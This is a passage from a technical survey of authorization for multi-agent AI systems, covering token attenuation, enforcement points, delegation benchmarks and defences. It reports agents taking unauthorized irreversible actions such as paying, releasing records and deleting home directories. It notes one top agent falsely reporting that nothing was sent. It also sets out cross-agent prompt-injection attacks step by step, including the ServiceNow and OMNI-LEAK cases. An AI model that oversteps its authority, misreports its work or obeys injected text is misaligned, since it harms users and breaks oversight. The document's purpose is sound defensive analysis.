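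3. For every later request, the program signs a new proof. The proof covers the request's address and method, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving service checks the signature, and checks that the proof matches both the token and the request.

Someone who finds the token in a log file cannot use it, because they cannot sign the proof. Binding the token protects against simple theft but does not narrow its permissions, so a child may still hold all of its parent's permissions. It also does not help if the attacker controls the program that holds the key. Fett and colleagues exclude that case, giving the example of malicious code running inside a web application. Prompt injection has a similar effect on an agent, because the harness signs the hijacked agent's requests with the correct key.

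Parent and child agents also need separate keys. If they run in one process and share a key, the child can use any of the parent's tokens that it comes across.

Several people have published Internet-Drafts (working documents that expire after about six months) proposing formats that combine a chain of narrowing permissions with stronger checks. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. The holder can derive another token with equal or narrower authority, within limits on depth and lifetime, and a service can check the chain without contacting the issuer.

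On the IETF's OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) objected that parent tokens remain valid after an agent derives a child token, and that only the last token in the chain appears to be bound to its holder. A child agent that received the parent token along with its own might therefore use the parent token, which grants broader permission. A child could receive both because it may have to present the tokens above its own to prove where its permission came from.

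Asor's September version, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, would also limit amounts, which the plain subset rule does not. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, keep the existing exchange and add common rules for preserving and validating the list of actors. Niyikiza's draft is an individual submission with no formal standing in the IETF's standards process. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, cautions that a few early sources share the intuition that permissions should narrow at every step, but that this is not yet a settled consensus.

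### Enforcement outside the model

A narrow token protects nothing unless a program checks it, and that program should not be the model. Muruaga gives the example of a prompt that tells an agent to always ask before deleting. The model may overlook this instruction, or an attacker may override it. An enforcement point is software outside the model that receives each request before the tool runs, compares it with the agent's permissions, and allows or refuses it without calling the model.

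*AGENTCAP*'s enforcement point starts from the child's token and works back to the root. At each step, it checks the signature, whether the child's authority was an attenuation of its parent's when it was delegated, and whether it has been revoked. It repeats these checks for every verification, even if an earlier one succeeded. A request to widen authority counts as malformed, so no policy setting can approve it.

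Tran-Truong and colleagues tested how much difference such a check makes. They combined five office workflows, such as sorting email and reviewing code, with three ways to inject an instruction and three kinds of violation, which gave 45 attacked cases. Two openly available models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of these cases, and the enforcement point blocked it every time. Since the models themselves offered almost no protection, the result strongly supports deciding outside the model whether an action is allowed.

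In a separate set of 90 longer runs, the share of runs with a leak fell from 84.4% to 20%, and the agents still completed all their tasks. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that no system of this kind can prevent every leak if it ignores the content and amount of the data. If an agent is allowed to send messages to a destination that an outsider can see, it can put a secret in one of those messages.

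The checks take very little time. Muruaga measured a delay of 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of decisions. They had a greater effect on how much work the agents finished. Across 949 test cases that combined a user's task with an injected one, the share of users' tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A company that sees its agents fail more often will be tempted to loosen the permissions.

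An enforcement point also controls only the actions that pass through it, and a script that C2 schedules through the operating system may reach the database by another route. Checking actions does not make up for a grant that was too broad, and Microsoft's Entra would allow such a grant for D. An organisation therefore needs to check every action and every new grant.

### An audit of agent frameworks

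Developers seldom build agents from nothing. They usually start with a framework, a library of ready-made code for running agents and connecting them to tools. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether popular frameworks would contain an agent whose output an attacker fully controlled. They considered four threats:

- A confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate permissions that an attacker tricks into using them on the attacker's behalf.
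- Theft of a token, which the attacker then uses elsewhere.
- Injected text that leads an agent to obtain or use more permission than its task requires.
- A compromised child agent that holds more permission than its task requires.

They derived eight requirements from these and assessed which ones the existing standards can meet. The table gives their ratings for the four mechanisms described above.

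| Requirement | Token Exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit | DPoP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traces back to a person's grant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delegation can only narrow scope | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A token works only for its holder | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Credentials are short-lived | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Keys change automatically | No | No | No | No |
| Revocation takes effect promptly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
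| The audit log is complete and tamper-evident | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Decisions happen outside the model | No | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the four changes keys automatically, though SPIFFE does. The ratings are Dantuluri and Sundi's reading of the specifications, and some are generous. For example, Macaroons and Biscuit get a "yes" in the last row because a service can check them without a model, but neither format requires a developer to set up such a service.

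The frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were vulnerable to all four threats. The fourth subject, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), is a standard for connecting agents to tools. Its rules restrict each token to one server and support short token lifetimes, which partly protects against theft, but they do not narrow permission as it passes from one agent to another.

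Dantuluri and Sundi based these findings on running LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and reading only the specification of MCP. Their two ratings of MCP differ on key changes, revocation and auditing, but agree that it lacks attenuation. None of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, and developers can add one, but the result is still worrying because many probably leave the defaults alone. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, and a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication.

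They then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. At every delegation, the broker issues a new short-lived token that has narrower permissions and is bound to the child. It also checks every tool call. The broker blocked all four threats and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens, but the forgeries were random or altered tokens, which mainly test a signature method that was already well established. As they expected, the broker did not stop an attacker who could present the victim's identity as well as its token.

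The paper tests what a compromised child agent could do across 2,000 randomised scenarios. The artificial test environment had 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool and a resource. When the parent passed down an ordinary bearer token unchanged, the child could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5.

The ratio of 5,400 to 1 depends on the size of the environment and would double if the number of available actions doubled. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and instead emphasize that the child's reach stays the same however large the company's systems become. That is an advantage, but their test did not use a language model, and they have not released the broker's code. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

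The figure of 1.5 is just the average size of the subtasks in the experiment. The test gave the broker an exact list of the actions each child needed. In the supplier comparison, somebody would have to work out that C1 needs the invoices and one table, and the broker would enforce their list as strictly even if it were wrong.

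## How a user's limits are lost as tasks are handed down

A list of permissions can match the work exactly and still omit a limit the user set. Suppose the purchasing manager asks P to prepare this week's supplier payments and adds, "Issue nothing until I approve." P's credential for the payment system covers both drafting and issuing, so the manager's limit appears only in P's instructions. If P hands the work to a child agent and omits that sentence, the child receives no record of the limit. The first premise still holds, because the child has no more permission than P, but the second premise, that permissions express the limits the user set, fails.

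### What authorization drift is

Authorization drift is the weakening or loss of a user's limits as agents restate a task to one another, with no attacker involved. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies a limit as preserved, weakened or absent after each handoff, the message with which one agent passes work to another. Drift has occurred if the limit is weakened or absent by the time the task reaches the agent that acts under it. An agent also weakens a limit by treating a condition as already met. For example, an agent does not have permission to pay just because the preparations are finished or another agent thinks the batch is ready.

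In the payments example, P might pass the work to a child agent, E, which passes it to F, which passes it to G.

| Message | What the receiving agent reads | The manager's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to P | "Prepare this week's supplier payments. Issue nothing until I approve." | Present |
| P to E | "Check this week's supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval." | Weakened |
| E to F | "Prepare the approved batch of supplier payments." | Weakened, because E treats the approval as given |
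| F to G | "Process this week's supplier payments." | Absent |

Each message is a plausible summary of the one before. P turns a prohibition into a description of the batch, E misreads the description, and F leaves it out. G then uses a valid credential to pay the suppliers, as F told it to. Because all three pass on the task itself, the work looks correct until the manager sees the bank statement.

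The same payment could have other causes:

- In an attack, someone plants text that leads G to pay.
- In a model error, G receives the limit intact and pays anyway, or misreads a figure and pays the wrong amount.
- In an over-broad grant, somebody gives G the power to issue payments although its job is only to prepare them. This fault exists before any agent restates anything.

An investigator can often tell drift from model error by reading the message that G received. An over-broad grant can accompany either, and it usually determines how much harm results. If G had been unable to issue payments, F's careless message would have produced only an error. But the manager does want the suppliers paid after approving the batch, so the system needs a way to withhold payment permission until then.

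### 600 office tasks without an attacker

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 simulated tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Every task combines work that the agents must do with reserved actions, which they may not take until the user approves. About 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. In one task, the agents must look up the queue of vendor payments, fetch the purchase orders and delivery records, check for anomalies and draft a batch. Without approval, they must not issue a payment, email the vendor a confirmation, change a payment's status or post to the ledger. Each task gives the agents about 11 tools, which cover both the permitted work and the reserved actions. No text tries to mislead the agents, so their only temptation to overstep is the wish to finish the job.

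Xu and colleagues gave the same tasks to a single agent, to supervisor trees and to peer networks. In a tree, a top agent divides the work between two agents below it, which may divide it again, and the workers at the bottom do most of it. In a peer network, any agent can hand the work to any other, up to six times. Two further arrangements gave the agents specialised roles, making nine arrangements in total. The researchers tried six model configurations, five using a single model and one using a mixture, and report 90,000 runs, of which 57,600 included a defence. The published counts for one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fit 200 tasks per arrangement better than 600, so the true total may be closer to 80,000.

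The table shows averages for the five single-model configurations without a defence. A task counts as completed only if the agents carried out every required step.

| Arrangement | Agents | Tool calls per run | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorized action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 6 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 | 10 | 87.0% | 0.8% |
| Peer network | 4 | 10 | 86.3% | 0.8% |
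| Peer network | 8 | 10 | 85.7% | 0.6% |
| Tree, one level | 3 | 15 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Tree, two levels | 7 | 33 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Tree, three levels | 15 | 69 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Developers like trees because they complete more tasks, but the third level of supervision raises the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorized actions by 8.1 points. The largest peer network has as many agents doing the work as the deepest tree does, yet its agents rarely take unauthorized actions, so adding agents is not enough to cause them.

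The cause is harder to identify because depth, the number of agents, handoffs and tool calls all rise together in the trees. An agent that makes more calls has more opportunities to make a forbidden one. Dividing the published counts of reserved actions by the number of tool calls gives about 1 per 1,000 calls in peer networks, 5 in one-level trees, and 11 in both two-level and three-level trees. The extra calls can explain most of the increase from two levels to three, but not the difference between trees and peer networks.

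Some of that difference may come from the prompts. Xu and colleagues told the workers in trees to complete their part "end-to-end" and to use all relevant tools. They did not give peers this instruction, and they told the single agent to stay within what the user had asked for. But they also required supervisors to include a labelled section on the user's authorization boundary in every message to the agents below, and limits still went missing.

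### How much of the overstepping is drift

The 19.8% figure counts unauthorized actions, which software can identify with certainty. Xu and colleagues had another language model judge from the handoffs whether the limit had reached the agents that acted. The two measures match poorly. In three-level trees, Qwen3.7 Plus took an unauthorized action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found a lost limit in only 1.3%. Across the five models, the published rates imply that the judge classified the limit as intact in more than four-fifths of the three-level runs with an unauthorized action.

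The judge may have missed many losses, although it found 83% of those that people had identified in a validation set. If it did not, the workers received the limit and overstepped it anyway, which is model error. The paper's counts also conflict, since one table lists 733 losses for Qwen while the rates elsewhere imply about 55. The benchmark therefore gives good evidence that overstepping is more common in deep trees, but much weaker evidence about how often drift causes it.

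GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern, losing the user's limit in 44.7% of multi-agent runs but taking an unauthorized action in only 0.6%, apparently because its workers were cautious even without the instruction. Xu and colleagues then put Sol at the top and used a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 Nano, for every agent below. Averaged over the four kinds of tree, unauthorized actions occurred in 1.0% of tasks with Sol throughout, 9.4% with Nano throughout and 24.9% with Sol directing Nano agents.

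Sol and Nano together did worse than either model alone, which is the best evidence in the paper that drift causes harm. Sol tends to leave the limit out, and Nano tends to act on whatever it receives. Companies have a reason to choose this arrangement, because most of the agents in a tree are workers and using a cheap model for them saves money. Testing the two models separately would not reveal the problem.

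Two recorded runs of the mixture show how the limit is lost. In one, a school had requested a child's immunization record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before it left the clinic. The top agent passed this condition on correctly to two supervisors, but one of them sent its two workers an empty message. Both workers reconstructed the task without the condition and sent the record to the school. The agents under the other supervisor kept the condition, so they stopped at the draft and asked the user. At the end, the top agent wrongly reported that nothing had gone to the school, which took away the user's best chance of noticing the error.

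In the other run, Sol left out the limit at the first handoff. Its instructions for a cardiologist's letter ran to about 1,700 characters and asked for the letter to be clearly marked for signature, but did not say that it must stay in the clinic until the doctor had signed it. Three workers each sent the letter to the referring doctor, released it to the patient's portal and filed it in an outside record system. In runs that used Sol throughout, 92% of the losses occurred at the first handoff. A deeper tree may therefore cause harm mainly by adding more agents that have tools but were never told the limit.

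### Checking against the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences, both of which work outside the agents and check every tool call. The first, called Source, goes back to what the user originally wrote:

1. Before the work starts, a separate model reads the user's request and the names and descriptions of the tools. It writes one rule for each tool, stating what the tool may be used on and whether the agents may use it now, only after approval, or never.
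2. The system stores these rules where no agent can change them.
3. When an agent calls a tool, the system gives the call two scores. The scope score is 0 if the call is within what the rule covers, 1 if this is unclear and 2 if it is outside. The stage score is 0 for "now", 1 for "after approval" and 2 for "never".
4. The higher score decides the outcome:

verdict = max(scope, stage)

A verdict of 0 allows the call, 1 sends a question to the user, and 2 refuses the call. If G tries to issue a payment from the prepared batch, the scope score is 0 and the stage score is 1, so the manager receives a question. What F told G makes no difference, because the rule came from the manager's own sentence.

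Source reduced unauthorized actions in all six configurations. With the mixture of Sol and Nano, for example, the share of multi-agent tasks with unauthorized actions fell from 12.5% to 2.0%. Source also lowered the completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall and increased the number of tokens, the units of text that models process and developers pay for, by 6.6% to 19.3%.

No real user took part, and the software answered "yes" to every question. The system had asked first about most of the unauthorized actions that remained. When Xu and colleagues rescored the runs as if the user had always refused, the rate of unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less. Completion fell by up to a further 1.1 points in five configurations and by 5.8 points with Sol. Results for a real user who reads the questions should lie between these extremes. Consent fatigue seems a modest risk here, since the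 system asked about only 1.1% to 2.7% of tool calls, which is one or two questions even for a three-level tree with 69 calls.

The weakness of Source is that it relies on one reading of one request. If the separate model misinterprets a vague sentence, the system will enforce that error at every call. Xu and colleagues tested only limits that the user stated explicitly and did not change during the task. A manager who writes "sort out the payments" and clarifies the request an hour later would be a harder case.

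### Why a narrowing policy blocked the work

The second defence, Chain, starts from the same rules but passes them from agent to agent. At each handoff, another model proposes narrower rules for the next agent's part of the work, and ordinary code rejects anything that would widen them. This is the same attenuation used for tokens, applied to a policy instead of a credential.

Chain was the safer defence, with unauthorized actions in at most 0.2% of tasks, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the agents needed to make. Completion fell by 5.0 to 36.3 points, with the largest loss in the mixture of Sol and Nano.

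The model that narrows the rules sees the parent's policy, the child's part of the task, the child's role and the list of tools. It never sees the user's request. It has to guess what the child and all of the child's descendants will need, and it often removes too much. Since the code forbids any widening, no later agent can restore what an earlier one has lost. Even a small rate of error adds up under such a rule. If each handoff had a 10% chance of removing a permission that the work requires, the chance of losing it somewhere in three handoffs would be

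1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Agents lose the user's limits when they restate a task in words, and under Chain they lose the user's permissions in much the same way. Losing permissions is safer than losing limits, but it can make the system useless.

The lost work came from the decisions to narrow, which relied on poor estimates of what each child's task needed, so this result is limited evidence against attenuation. The rule against widening worked as intended. It also allows a parent to pass on its policy unchanged, and if every agent did so, the chain would give exactly the same verdicts as Source. Xu and colleagues did not test a version in which the narrowing model could read the original request, which would have been a fairer comparison.

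An attenuated token could still carry a user's limit safely if software copied the limit directly from the request into the first token, so that no agent had to repeat it. For the supplier payments, a macaroon could include a caveat that requires proof from another service that the manager has approved. E, F and G would all inherit the caveat, regardless of their instructions. Any further narrowing should be cautious or done by a person who knows the work.

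### The Codex deletion of July 2026

Xu and colleagues introduce their benchmark with an accident involving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On July 10, 2026, the technology investor Matt Shumer had an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol clean up a project directory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a child agent reviewing the work reportedly got a folder's location wrong and ran a command to delete Shumer's home directory, where a Mac keeps its user's personal files. Shumer stopped the command after it had deleted most of them.

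The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's engineering lead for Codex. Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that such deletions most commonly happened when a user had turned on full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or its automatic review. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network connections, whatever commands the program issues. The model would try to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the home directory, to a temporary folder, and would then delete the real home directory by mistake. In another passage, quoted on Slashdot, Sottiaux wrote that OpenAI did not want this behaviour even in full-access mode and would add safeguards.

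Xu and colleagues think the deletion has the same structure as the failures in their benchmark. OpenAI's explanation does not support that reading. OpenAI attributes the deletion to an overly broad grant combined with a model error, and mentions no instruction lost between agents. A similar accident in December 2025 suggests that this kind of mistake can happen without delegation. Willison (2025) quotes a command in which Claude Code listed three project folders for deletion and then added the symbol for the entire home directory, and mentions no handoff.

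eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that another Codex user, the developer Joey Kudish, said Sol had finished the task and then begun a cleanup that nobody had requested. A parent agent passed an incorrect or incomplete path to a child, which started deleting files from Kudish's home directory. He recovered them from backups. This case is closer to drift because the handoff corrupted information, but that information was the location of the files, not a limit Kudish had set.

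Shumer's case is still a clear failure of the second premise. The task concerned one project directory, but the permission covered the whole home directory, so the child agent could delete it with no more access than its parent had. OpenAI documents an `Auto` setting in which Codex can edit files freely in the working directory but must ask before editing anything elsewhere. That permission would have been much closer to what Shumer wanted, and the same mistaken command should have led to a question or an error.

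Vaughan (2026) states in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that none of the reported deletions happened with the sandbox or approval settings on, but OpenAI's phrase "most commonly" leaves room for exceptions. In August, OpenAI changed Codex to check a deletion's target before carrying it out, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a second-hand summary of a report by the news site The Decoder. The company also closed off a way for full access to be turned on unintentionally. If that is accurate, some users may have given their agents access to all their files without deciding to.

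## Tricking an agent into misusing its permissions

In the payments example, F misled G by accident. An attacker can do the same on purpose by supplying text to an agent that holds a permission the attacker lacks. An agent that acts on such text is a confused deputy, the first of the four threats in Dantuluri and Sundi's audit.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave the problem its name, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its home folder so that it could record statistics, and the same folder held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user wasn't allowed to write to that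 file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy traced the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, with no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both name a file and grant permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

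*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) applies the idea to agents. If R is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with access to the personnel database supplies the list. The company could prevent this by giving the agent only the employee's permissions.

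That definition is too narrow to cover prompt injection. If a supplier hides an instruction in a brochure, the manager whose agent reads it may have every right to the data involved. The supplier lacks that right, and the software usually doesn't record who wrote which sentence.

### Theft, escalation and confusion

A confused deputy is easily mistaken for two other problems, which have different remedies.

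| Problem | Who makes the request | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | The thief | Someone else uses the agent's token | Binding the token to its holder |
| Privilege escalation | The agent or the attacker | Someone obtains a permission that nobody meant to grant | Refusing any grant wider than the parent's |
| Confused deputy | The agent, with its own token | The agent uses a valid permission for the wrong person | Checking what led to the request |

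*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation more broadly, as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires, so a confused deputy is one form of it. That makes sense from the attacker's side, since the attacker gains power. Defenders still need to distinguish the two, because a system that refuses every attempt to widen a permission can remain vulnerable to a confused deputy attack.

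Suppose C1 can only do what its task requires, which is read the invoices and write to supplier_scores. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to give its sender the highest score. If C1 obeys, the enforcement point allows the write because C1 is permitted to write to that table. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains this with two graphs, one of who passed authority to whom and the other of where information came from. Attenuation limits only the passing of authority, so it doesn't stop an attack that arrives in the information C1 reads.

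Narrow permissions still reduce the damage. As Muruaga points out, an agent that cannot send email cannot email documents to an attacker, whatever it reads. But every agent needs some permissions to do its job, and an attacker may still trick it into misusing those. Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers made 272,000 attempts and succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even at such low rates, an attacker can keep trying, because sending another brochure takes little effort.

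### How an attack passes from one agent to another

The agent that reads outside text often lacks the permission the attacker wants, so the attack has to go through a second agent that has it. The first agent reads the hostile text and includes a request in its message to the second, which trusts the message and carries out the request with its own permissions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that the attacker needs no access to the messages between agents, because the first agent relays the attack through its normal channel.

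*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan et al., 2026) tested this on a company assistant in which a central agent could pass questions to a database agent and have a notification agent send emails. The database agent could read a private table only when the user had permission to see it, so an attacker without permission couldn't get the data by asking for it. The attacker instead planted instructions in a public table and waited for someone with permission to ask a harmless question that made the database agent read that table. The database agent then fetched the private data and told the central agent to have it emailed out, which the notification agent did.

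Four of the five models were vulnerable to at least one version of the attack, even though the access control on the private table worked as designed. The attack failed against Claude Sonnet 4 in all 3,000 runs. These models are no longer current, so the attack's method matters more than its success rates.

Models may also trust other agents too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) found that all 18 models tested would carry out a harmful request from another agent, including some that had refused the same request from a user or a document. Newer models may well be more careful, but a developer who tests an agent only on hostile users and documents could miss this weakness.

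An agent added to review other agents' requests can itself be compromised. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a chain of four agents in which a "Validator" had to approve each action before an "Executor" took it. They then replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe action went through, but none did when a separate program also checked each action against a written policy. Requiring a signed token made no difference if the attacker had the signing key.

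In another test, a document contained a hidden forged approval. The Validator let no unsafe action through, but it also rejected 49.1% of legitimate tasks, apparently because the forged approval made them look suspicious. An attacker could therefore disrupt the work without deceiving the Validator. A filter that removed such approval claims cut that rate to 7.4%. The study used one model and 60 tasks, and its policy classified every task correctly, which a company's own policy is unlikely to do.

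### ServiceNow's Now Assist

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests, such as reports of broken laptops. Its Now Assist product adds agents that can find one another and share work. The security company AppOmni found that an ordinary user could exploit this to misuse an administrator's agents (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Aaron Costello of AppOmni set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read and summarised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello also created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and had this user file one containing hidden instructions. When the administrator had the first agent process that ticket, the agent brought in the second, which copied a confidential ticket's contents into the user's own ticket, where the user could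 read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

In other tests, Costello got the agents to email records to an outsider and to give a user the administrator role. The second attack was privilege escalation in the strict sense, carried out through a confused deputy.

Three default settings allowed the agents to work together:

- Both of the language models on offer supported agent discovery.
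- Agents that a company published to the same channel automatically joined the same team.
- Other agents on the team could discover a new agent as soon as someone published it.

By default, the agents also ran with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. That rule would have protected the salary list, because the employee had no access to it, but here it let an ordinary user's instructions run with an administrator's permissions.

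Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions and differed in their tools, although TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes the attack as low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. Attenuation between the two agents would have blocked this version, because the second agent could not have updated a ticket on behalf of one that could only read. It would not have helped if the first agent's job had included writing to tickets, which is not unusual for an agent that sorts them.

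ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that "it isn't a bug in the AI". The company has a point, since customers can change the settings, but AppOmni says most administrators do not know that the components behind agent discovery exist. Safer defaults would have protected those customers better than clearer documentation.

AppOmni advises companies to require a person's approval before an agent uses tools that change records or send email, and to put agents with different jobs on separate teams. It also sells a product that monitors agents for such attacks, but companies can take both measures without it.

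### Allowed actions that cause harm together

The argument that more agents add no risk also assumes that individually allowed actions are safe in combination. Suppose the manager lets P read the invoices and email suppliers for new quotes, and P needs both permissions for its task. If P tells one supplier what a competitor charges, it leaks a confidential price using only allowed actions. A sentence in a brochure could cause this, but P might also do it just to complete its task, because quoting a competitor's price is a good way to get a discount.

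Dividing the work makes the problem harder to see. The manager could let C1 read the invoices and have another child, C3, send the emails. Neither child can leak a price alone, but C1 reports to P, and P tells C3 what to write. An auditor who checks each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong with either child.

*AGATE* (2026) calls the deliberate version a compositional attack. Agents also made such mistakes in the simulated offices of *ClawsBench* (2026), where they forwarded internal financial data to outside recipients. Some removed the budget figures but still wrote to people who should have received nothing. In a test reported in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents could read certain data but had explicit instructions restricting its use. They still put the data into tool calls in 40 of 90 sessions.

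Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested guards for an agent that shared calendar details in steps. Each step was allowed, but the steps could together reveal more than the user had agreed to disclose. Without a guard, Qwen3-30B overshared in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task reduced this to 20, while one that kept a running total of what had been shared reduced it to zero and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Gemma-4 never overshared, even without a guard.

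A running total cannot catch every leak. Suppose P is allowed to use only public prices when negotiating with supplier B, but makes a lower offer after reading supplier A's invoice. The email contains no confidential figure, and the offer looks reasonable. Someone can detect the leak only by comparing this run with another in which only A's invoice differs.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no leak of this kind. Each run complies with the policy when viewed alone, so flagging it would be a false alarm. They also asked nine models to judge such a case step by step, 30 times each. Eight never objected, and the ninth blocked three of the 30, compared with one in a harmless control. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it 17 times.

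This kind of leak may be rare in practice, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in 80 runs. A company that worries about it can withhold A's invoice from whichever agent writes to B, though that agent would then negotiate with less information. Withholding the invoice seems more practical than running every negotiation twice.

### Following information from source to action

Ji and colleagues propose a defence called SEAgent. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules, rather than the owner of each file or program, determine what is allowed.

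1. Developers label every agent, tool and document store. A tool's labels state, for example, whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its actions are, and whether its output is private or untrustworthy.
2. While the agents work, SEAgent maintains a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and document stores.
3. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of rules. Each rule describes a path and certain labels, and states whether to allow the action, refuse it or ask the user.
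4. The first rule that matches decides. If none matches, the action goes ahead.

One rule forbids unverified outside information from leading to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity. If ServiceNow's tickets were labeled "unverified", this rule would block the attack on Now Assist regardless of which agent made the final call, because the path runs from the ticket through both agents to the update.

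On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also blocked every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, another benchmark. These results cover only hostile text in tool outputs and document stores. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and worked through a single example, in which SEAgent's rules stopped a search agent from getting a front door unlocked.

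SEAgent's effect on ordinary work was mixed. In one version of a benchmark, it chose the right tools and arguments about as often as an undefended agent, but raised false alarms in two tasks. With its memory component switched on, it scored 50.0% on tasks that needed two tools, compared with 74.4% for the undefended agent. The multi-agent tests used simulated tools without labels or active rules, so the rules' effect on ordinary multi-agent work is unknown.

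The protection depends entirely on the labels, which cannot change while the agents run. Both false alarms occurred because Ji and colleagues had labelled Wikipedia as unverified. They suggest labelling it as trusted in real use, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would reopen the route that the rule closes. Labelling whole tools can also block legitimate actions. A rule against sending invoice data by email would stop P from leaking prices, but it would also stop P from asking a supplier to correct its own invoice.

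### Judging each action against earlier ones

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* tracks actions instead of information. Its enforcement point keeps a history of the kinds of action the agents have taken in a session and checks each new request against a list of forbidden combinations. If the list pairs reading confidential data with sending it outside, an agent that has done the first cannot do the second. The list can also include longer sequences, such as reading a secret, copying it to another file and sending that file to a colleague. The enforcement point also checks the agent's identity and scope, whether the action fits the declared task, and whether a person has approved any high-impact action.

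Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can produce a forbidden outcome if the list covers every such outcome and the system admits actions one at a time. Without the second condition, two child agents working in parallel could each take one action of a forbidden pair before the history recorded either.

The tests include 3,154 instances, some of which overlap. In the main security tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, on the assumption that the attacker had already hijacked the model. The results therefore measure how well the checks work, not how well the model resists hijacking.

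| Attack | Succeeded without the checks | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data or money out, AgentDojo | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The attacks in the 60.4% are the clearest examples of the confused deputy problem. Each needs only one action, which is within the agent's scope, so there is no suspicious combination of actions to detect. Someone would have to check the details of the action, such as the account number on a payment.

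The zeros depend on a complete list. When Muruaga removed a single pair from it, 39.9% of the attempted data thefts on InjecAgent succeeded. The checks also reduce task completion, as mentioned earlier. Completion fell by 13.9 points under a strict setting that refused every action needing approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. In the banking tasks, the strict setting reduced completion from 68.8% to 50.0%.

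A more basic difficulty is that some tasks require both actions in a forbidden pair. The manager has asked P to read the invoices and email the suppliers, so P cannot do its job without an exception. *Bounded Agents* allows one when the declared task explicitly requires both actions, but the ban then no longer prevents P from leaking a price. The method works best against combinations of actions that the user never needed.

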